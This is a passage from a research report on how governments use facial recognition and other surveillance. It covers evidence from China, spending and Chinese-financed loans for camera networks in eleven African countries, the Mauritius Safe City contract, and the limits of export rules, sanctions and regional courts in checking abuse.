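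Xu also argues that surveillance harms people who never protest. A government that cannot identify its determined opponents has to keep the whole public content with welfare and services, but it can cut back on these once it knows whom to arrest. Counties with the first phase of the system did spend less on welfare than the comparison predicts, by about 31 million yuan per county, and about 29 million yuan more on security.

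The evidence for the camera phase is less convincing. Grain and cotton production grew more slowly in the pilot counties, which Xu interprets as a sign of weaker public support for farming. But rapid town expansion could also slow the growth of farm production, and counties with expanding towns would be likely places to install cameras.

### Experiments on the chilling effect

Records of protests and prisoners leave out people who decide not to speak or march. Xu (2022) studied these people using an experiment, a national survey and a comparison based on the 2015 explosion in the Chinese port of Tianjin. He found that digital surveillance and human informers both deter political participation. He also argues that digital surveillance can spread quickly because people find it less intrusive than informers and resist it less.

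Resistance to surveillance may depend on what people think it is for. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 respondents. They asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. All respondents read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state used it for control. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh the benefits of each measure against its risks rather than accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole.

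Fear of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored. This fits Iran's experience, where more women uncovered their hair while the state was expanding its monitoring. But someone who gets used to a camera at a crossing may still be afraid of one at a protest, where the penalty is much worse.

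These experiments isolate the effect of surveillance better than the interviews in Buenos Aires and Kenya do, because they compare people who received different information. However, what someone says in a survey may differ from what they do when a friend invites them to a march. People in China also have good reason to be careful about criticising surveillance in an online questionnaire.

The results may not apply in countries where being identified has milder or harsher consequences. Researchers could test this by running the same survey in several countries. In each country, they would tell a random half of respondents that police will use facial recognition at a march, then ask all respondents whether they would attend. If the warning discouraged more people where courts are weaker, even after accounting for how often police use violence, that would be direct evidence of a distinct risk.

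### Secret purchases, reverse causes and expert opinion

Like Feldstein's list of countries, the trade data probably miss secret purchases, such as Iran's purchase of FindFace, and they count a small software licence the same way as a national camera network. The studies will understate how much of this technology the harshest governments buy if those governments hide the most, and will exaggerate China's preference for selling to dictators if journalists look hardest for such sales. Both biases are plausible and may be present in the same data.

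Repressive governments may also buy more surveillance technology because they already face unrest. *AI-tocracy* found that unrest leads to purchases, so cameras and repression could be correlated even if the cameras did nothing. Comparing this year's repression with last year's purchases only partly solves this problem, because governments plan ahead, as Uganda's opposition accused its government of doing before the 2021 election.

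Expert ratings avoid the need for purchase records, but experts cannot rate what they do not know about. Pakistan's phone-tapping system was largely hidden from the public until companies described it to a judge in 2024. Experts also know which countries are dictatorships, which may influence their scores. Frantz and colleagues used V-Dem's expert ratings to measure both digital repression and state violence, so a rater who heard about a brutal year might have raised both. The researchers used a second measure of violence as a check, but the digital ratings still came from experts.

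Protest counts based on newspaper reports have a similar problem. An internet shutdown or a frightened press can reduce the number of protests recorded without reducing the number that take place. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally tolerate news of local unrest, and they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. That is a reasonable defence for China, but it would not work for a country that cuts off the internet during protests.

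More recent data will help with some of this. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) provides scores for 2004 to 2024, several years beyond the period Frantz and colleagues studied.

### What the studies support together

| Study | Places compared | Surveillance measured | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beraja and colleagues, 2023 | Prefectures in China | Police purchases of facial recognition | Unrest |
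| Beraja and colleagues, 2025 | 100 countries of all types | Announced sales | Quality of elections |
| Frantz and colleagues | Dictatorships | Expert ratings of internet control | Protest, violence and regime collapse |
| Xu, 2020 | Counties in China | Police databases and cameras | Security spending and political prisoners |

The evidence that surveillance adds to state power is strongest for China. Two studies with different data and methods found that police with more of the technology faced less unrest or detained more dissidents. Both studies have real weaknesses, but different ones, so it is unlikely that both results are accidents.

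The studies support the claim that abuse is more likely where governments face weaker limits. These governments buy Chinese surveillance technology during unrest, whereas strong democracies do not, and dictatorships use digital repression far more than their technical capacity would predict. The findings are mostly about what governments want to do. They do not show that the same camera causes more repression in Uganda than in Britain, and they include almost nothing about remedies for abuse.

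None of the four studies estimates *d*. The trade study includes both strong and weak democracies, but it measures elections, not arrests or violence, and it does not present the imports as the cause of the decline. Polity and the other regime scores measure elections and political competition more than courts, so even a clear difference between regimes would not show that the rule of law caused it.

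Huawei's camera projects could provide a better test, because the company has supplied both elected and unelected governments. Researchers could count arrests of protesters and journalists before and after each system began working, and compare the change with that in cities whose projects were delayed or cancelled. They would then check whether the change was larger in countries where courts rarely rule against the police. The hardest part would be finding out when the cameras started working, because governments often do not announce it.

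## Suppliers, loans and export rules

Few of the governments in this report built their own surveillance systems. A ministry with no engineers and little money can get cameras, software and a loan to pay for them in one deal with a foreign supplier. If such deals explain why surveillance spreads in poorer countries, then abuse there has different causes than in Britain, and rules on exporters could prevent some of it.

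### Eleven countries and $2 billion

In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, edited by Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi. The researchers found that eleven governments had spent at least $2 billion on camera networks that recognise faces or number plates. Ozibo (2026) lists the figures by country in *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*.

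| Country | Cost | Smart cameras, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 |
| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 |
| Zimbabwe | $10 million | Unknown |
| Algeria | Unknown | 5,000 |
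| Rwanda | Unknown | 849 |

These costs add up to $1.93 billion, slightly less than the $2 billion and $2.1 billion given in press reports. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) says the real figure must be higher because governments often keep such spending secret, two of the eleven countries published no figures, the accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and the total excludes Africa's other 44 countries.

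But the total includes money that did not buy facial recognition. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology*, traces Nigeria's $470 million to a police communications project announced in 2010. AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese lending, describes the project in *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*. The Chinese company ZTE was to supply a phone network with 1.5 million lines, video conferencing, police databases, an emergency number and about 2,000 street cameras. The network then lay idle for years because it cost too much to run, and vandals and careless drivers wrecked most of the camera equipment. The 10,000 smart cameras in the table may be the ones Lagos State added in 2019, in which case Nigeria's cost and camera figures come from different projects.

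The figure for Mauritius appears to be the full price of two 20-year leases rather than money already spent. Even if Mauritius had paid every instalment on time since signing in December 2017, it would have paid only about $170 million by March 2026. Nigeria and Mauritius make up almost half of the listed total, so that total is a better measure of the contracts governments have signed than of the facial recognition systems they have working.

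### Crime and missing laws

The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras had reduced terrorism or serious crime, although some had been running for five to ten years. Court records showed few prosecutions that relied on the footage. This does not show that the cameras are ineffective, because nobody had tested them properly. Roberts said his team had seen no effort to measure effectiveness in any of the countries, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes.

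Evidence of political use varies by country. In Mozambique, the researchers found cameras in places where the opposition is strong. That is suspicious, but opposition parties are often strongest in cities, where police would put cameras anyway. In Zimbabwe, the evidence IPS describes is government critics' fear that facial recognition is being used against them.

Almost none of the eleven countries has a law specifically on street cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Britain has no statute on police facial recognition either, so this gap alone cannot explain a difference in risk. The lack of remedy probably matters more. The study found that none of the eleven countries gives people an adequate way to get redress for errors or abuse, whereas Ed Bridges could use general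 privacy and equality law to make a British police force stop scanning faces.

The researchers recommend prior court warrants, independent oversight and contracts that limit the sharing of data abroad. A judge could issue a warrant for a search that follows one person through stored footage, but not for everyone who walks past a camera.

### How a tied loan works

Under a tied loan, the borrower must spend the money on suppliers the lender chooses. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives a typical example from researchers, in which China Eximbank, a state bank, lends a government $250 million on condition that it buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE. AidData records the terms of several real loans, including one in the Philippines described in *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase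 1*.

| Borrower | Year | Loan | Interest | Main supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 2010 | $399.5 million | 2.5% | ZTE |
| Zambia | 2016 | $178.5 million | Unknown | ZTE |
| Mauritius Telecom | 2018 | $73.7 million | 2% | Huawei |
| Philippines | 2021 | $275.9 million | 2% | A Chinese contractor using Huawei equipment |

The Nigerian and Zambian loans each equal 85% of the price of a ZTE contract, which suggests a standard formula that leaves the buyer to find only 15%. The Nigerian, Mauritian and Philippine loans run for 20 years, and the borrower repays no principal for the first seven. The officials who sign may therefore have left office before those repayments begin. Nigeria's first repayment of principal was due in December 2017, at least four years after some of the equipment had stopped working, and the last is due in 2030.

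These terms make it important for a legislature to act early, because one that controls the budget can block a project more easily before the debt exists. Nigeria's House of Representatives investigated the ZTE contract in 2011, after the government had signed both the contract and the loan. In the Philippines, Senator Ralph Recto called for an inquiry in January 2018, before the contract was signed, citing allegations of hacking and espionage against Huawei. In 2019 he pointed to a clause in the budget bill that would bar spending on surveillance suppliers considered a security risk. The project stopped in May 2022 because the ministry had no access to funds, though AidData does not say whether the clause was the cause.

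### One contract in Mauritius

Mauritius has a reputation as one of Africa's best democracies, so its Safe City contract is a good test of whether ordinary institutions can supervise such a deal. Most of what outsiders know comes from AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*, the national auditor, and a Hoover Institution paper that L'Express reprinted as *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* (2022).

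| Stage | What happened | Who could intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal, 2015 | Huawei made an offer that the government had not asked for | Parliament, but the first public mention came in the 2016–17 budget |
| Tender, 2017 | The government used a national security exemption to avoid competitive bidding | The prime minister, who decides when the exemption applies |
| Lease and loan, 2017–18 | Police leased the system from Mauritius Telecom, which borrowed from China Eximbank with a state guarantee | Members of parliament, who asked about the contracts but did not get to see them |
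| Installation, from 2019 | 18 months after the deadline, cameras were in place at 756 of 2,000 sites | The auditor, who reported the delays |
| Payment | Police paid about 760 million rupees by June 2020 | The auditor, who could not verify the payments |
| Use of data | Police, the phone company and a government data centre each featured in accounts of who held the recordings | The data protection office, unless the prime minister exempts the data |

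Mauritius's constitution gives the auditor access to all public accounts, but police withheld the Safe City contracts because of a confidentiality clause, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l’Audit- Safe City* (2021). The auditor doubted that the clause was constitutional, and police said they were asking the attorney general. Mauritius Times' *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers* reports that the prime minister later told parliament the auditor should have asked the attorney general.

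Secrecy clauses are common in infrastructure projects with Chinese finance, but this one was in a contract between the Mauritian police and a local phone company. The government had also chosen to lease through a company, which put much of the arrangement beyond parliament's reach. Mauritian officials could have agreed to show the contracts to their own auditor, whatever Huawei or the bank wanted.

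The technical problems were more ordinary. Planners switched to steel poles, the supplier had discontinued some of the communication equipment, and some cameras' serial numbers did not match the specifications. The government had not hired a consultant to manage the project. Such problems may delay any abuse, but they show that the state may have trouble finding out what it has bought.

The dispute over who holds the recordings is more serious for anyone who wants to complain, because a person who wanted footage deleted would not know whom to sue. The government said the police had them. Police officers then testified in court that Mauritius Telecom held them, and the company replied that they were at the government's own data centre.

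Without the auditor's report, the public would not know about the payment schedule, the delays or the refusal to hand over the contracts. Le Mauricien's *FCC* reports that Dev Sunassy, a member of the political group Linion Moris, has complained to the country's financial crimes commission about the renewal of a contract linked to the project.

### Chinese promotion or local demand

Huawei's unrequested offer to Mauritius fits the view that China is pushing surveillance on Africa. *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (Jili, 2025) reports that sixteen African governments were using the company's surveillance technology by October 2025. Since 2015 China has promoted such exports through its Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology projects abroad.

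Bulelani Jili, a researcher at Georgetown University, nevertheless thinks promotion is only part of the explanation. In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Jili argues that African leaders buy the systems because they are available and affordable and seem to answer real problems of crime and poor infrastructure. But Jili also warns against romanticising African choice, since leaders choose under constraints. A government that can get a cheap loan only for Chinese cameras, for example, has less freedom to choose another supplier.

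Iginio Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, also questions the idea that China exports a single authoritarian model. He found that China seems to have adapted to what its partners asked for, so the projects differ a good deal. That does not make China a neutral supplier. The policy brief *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* argues that lending with "no strings attached" favours whoever controls the state, because the government gets the tools without any safeguards for its critics.

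Zambia's purchase is good evidence of demand, because the government returned to a project it had cancelled and found lenders in three countries. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* records that Zambia cancelled its contract with ZTE in 2013, after a public outcry and allegations of corruption in the bidding, then signed with ZTE again in 2016. Zambia borrowed $178.5 million from China Development Bank and $78.6 million from the British branch of Citi, an American bank. TXF's *Zambia eyes CCTV project after Kexim loan* (2016) reported that South Korea's export bank had agreed to lend another $41.5 million for cameras in the capital.

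Demand and promotion probably reinforce each other. Cheap credit lets a poor government buy a large network at once, and the trade data in the previous section suggest that unrest makes some governments more eager to buy. If demand matters this much, a government that can't buy from one supplier will often buy from another.

### Suppliers outside China

Chinese companies supplied most of the camera systems in the eleven-country study, but Russia and South Korea each supplied three countries and the United Arab Emirates supplied two. The United States, Israel, France, Spain, Japan and Iran supplied one each.

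Western companies have a larger role in other kinds of surveillance. *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (Institute of Development Studies, 2023) reports that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spend at least $1 billion a year on contracts with companies in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel. That earlier study also covered phone and internet interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems. The two totals are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that street cameras account for a modest share of spending. The cases in this report also show the role of Western companies, with German phone-tapping technology in Pakistan, a British company's phone-tracking system in Kenya and an American face search service in Argentina.

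Western banks have also helped pay for Chinese equipment. Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, reports that Barclays Bank of Ghana lent $35.5 million towards 8,400 cameras there, alongside $200 million from China Eximbank. European and American regulators therefore have some influence over these purchases, though much less than if Western companies made most of the cameras.

### European and American export rules

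Companies that export from the EU must follow its dual-use regulation, which controls items with both civilian and military or security uses. Spyware and certain interception equipment always need a licence. Since 2021 other surveillance technology has also needed one if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter who learns that the buyer intends such a use must inform the authorities.

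This rule covers only technology specially designed for covert surveillance. A street camera in plain view may not qualify, although the European Commission's 2024 guidelines say that software that searches stored video for faces could. Companies can also sell from outside the EU. For example, EU export rules do not bind the Emirati company that supplied part of Pakistan's phone-tapping system.

In 2023 Munich prosecutors brought charges under the older licensing rules against four former managers of the German company FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. They alleged that the managers had used a Bulgarian company to disguise the sale. The charges came about eight years after the contract, too late to protect anyone whose phone the spyware had infected.

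The EU AI Act does even less about exports. Since February 2025 it has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places in the EU, with exceptions such as searches for kidnapping victims. It binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU, organisations that use them there, and companies and organisations elsewhere whose systems produce results for use in the EU. A European company can therefore sell a system to police in Africa that European police could not lawfully use in the same way. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to stop EU companies from exporting banned systems, but the final law left out that export ban.

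Even within the EU, police can sometimes avoid the ban by using retrospective searches, which the ban does not cover. In 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events, and this became an early test of the Act.

The US Entity List is a stronger tool. Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a licence, even if the sender is in another country. In 2019 the US government listed Hikvision and several other Chinese surveillance companies over their role in Xinjiang. The listing makes it harder for Hikvision to buy American components, but does not forbid African governments to buy its cameras. Hikvision can avoid much of the effect by using Chinese components.

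Listing can work better against a company that depends on American technology and Western customers. In February 2024 the United States listed Sandvine, the Canadian maker of Pakistan's first internet firewall, for supplying web-monitoring technology to Egypt's government. The company promised to leave non-democratic countries, and officials removed it from the list that October after it had left 32 countries. But such pressure has limits because another supplier can step in, as Geedge did after Sandvine's earlier departure from Pakistan.

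### Sanctions, loan conditions and moratoriums

The EU sanctioned NtechLab, the maker of FindFace, in 2023 because police had used its software against protesters in Moscow. The sanctions freeze any assets the company has in the EU and forbid people and businesses there to give it money or other resources. This may make it harder for NtechLab to raise money or hire partners in Europe, but the sanctions don't bind Iranian buyers. They also came four years after the Iranian licence, and an installed copy can keep running without any European involvement.

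Lenders could set conditions, such as a surveillance law or an independent audit, before they release money to build a system. Citi and Barclays had signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social standards for banks that finance large projects. But the version in force when they lent to Zambia and Ghana excluded loans directly to governments. The terms AidData lists for the Chinese loans cover interest, fees, guarantees and repayment.

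Lenders can act on human rights, as the World Bank did in Uganda, though not over surveillance. The Bank stopped approving new loans in August 2023 over a harsh law against homosexuality. It resumed in June 2025 after agreeing on safeguards for its own projects, although Uganda kept the law. A government with other lenders can refuse a condition or accept it only for the projects the lender pays for.

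Calls for a moratorium go further, but are usually not binding. In 2021 the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, asked states to stop selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until safeguards exist. Roberts wants a ban on facial recognition until countries have adequate rules. A temporary ban gives a country time to write a law, but the law has to be written before the ban ends. In a rare national moratorium in Africa, Morocco's data protection commission suspended the use of facial recognition by public bodies and companies while it consulted the public. The moratorium lapsed, and by August 2022 the authorities were seeking bids for a system at Rabat's airport.

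### Regional standards and courts

Africa has good written standards on surveillance but weak means of enforcing them. In 2019 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, declared that states should not collect people's communications indiscriminately and that targeted surveillance needs prior approval from an independent judge. The declaration guides courts but is not binding, and it mainly covers communications rather than street cameras.

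The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, a binding treaty, has been in force since June 2023. It requires states that process personal data for public security to do so under a law or regulation, and to consult their data protection authority before adopting it. The first fifteen countries to ratify included Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, but not Nigeria, Kenya or Uganda. The convention gives individuals no procedure to file a complaint against their government.

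The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can issue binding judgments, but individuals can sue there only if their state has agreed to allow it, and most states have not. Rwanda withdrew its agreement in 2016. West Africans have a better option in the court of the regional bloc ECOWAS, where people can sue a member state without first going through its national courts. In July 2022 that court ruled that Nigeria had acted unlawfully when it blocked Twitter for seven months. The government had already lifted the ban, and the court has no police or budget to force a state to comply. A Nigerian or Senegalese activist could still challenge a camera network there.

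Latin America has a stronger court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In a judgment published in 2024, it found that Colombia's intelligence agencies had unlawfully spied on a group of human rights lawyers for years. It ordered Colombia to change its intelligence laws and give victims access to information held about them. Argentina and Brazil accept the court's jurisdiction, and the court expects their judges to take its rulings into account.

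In 2019, Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia the year before, and Russia no longer carries out the court's judgments. India, Pakistan, Myanmar, Iran and China do not belong to any regional human rights court, so people there cannot get even a ruling of this kind.
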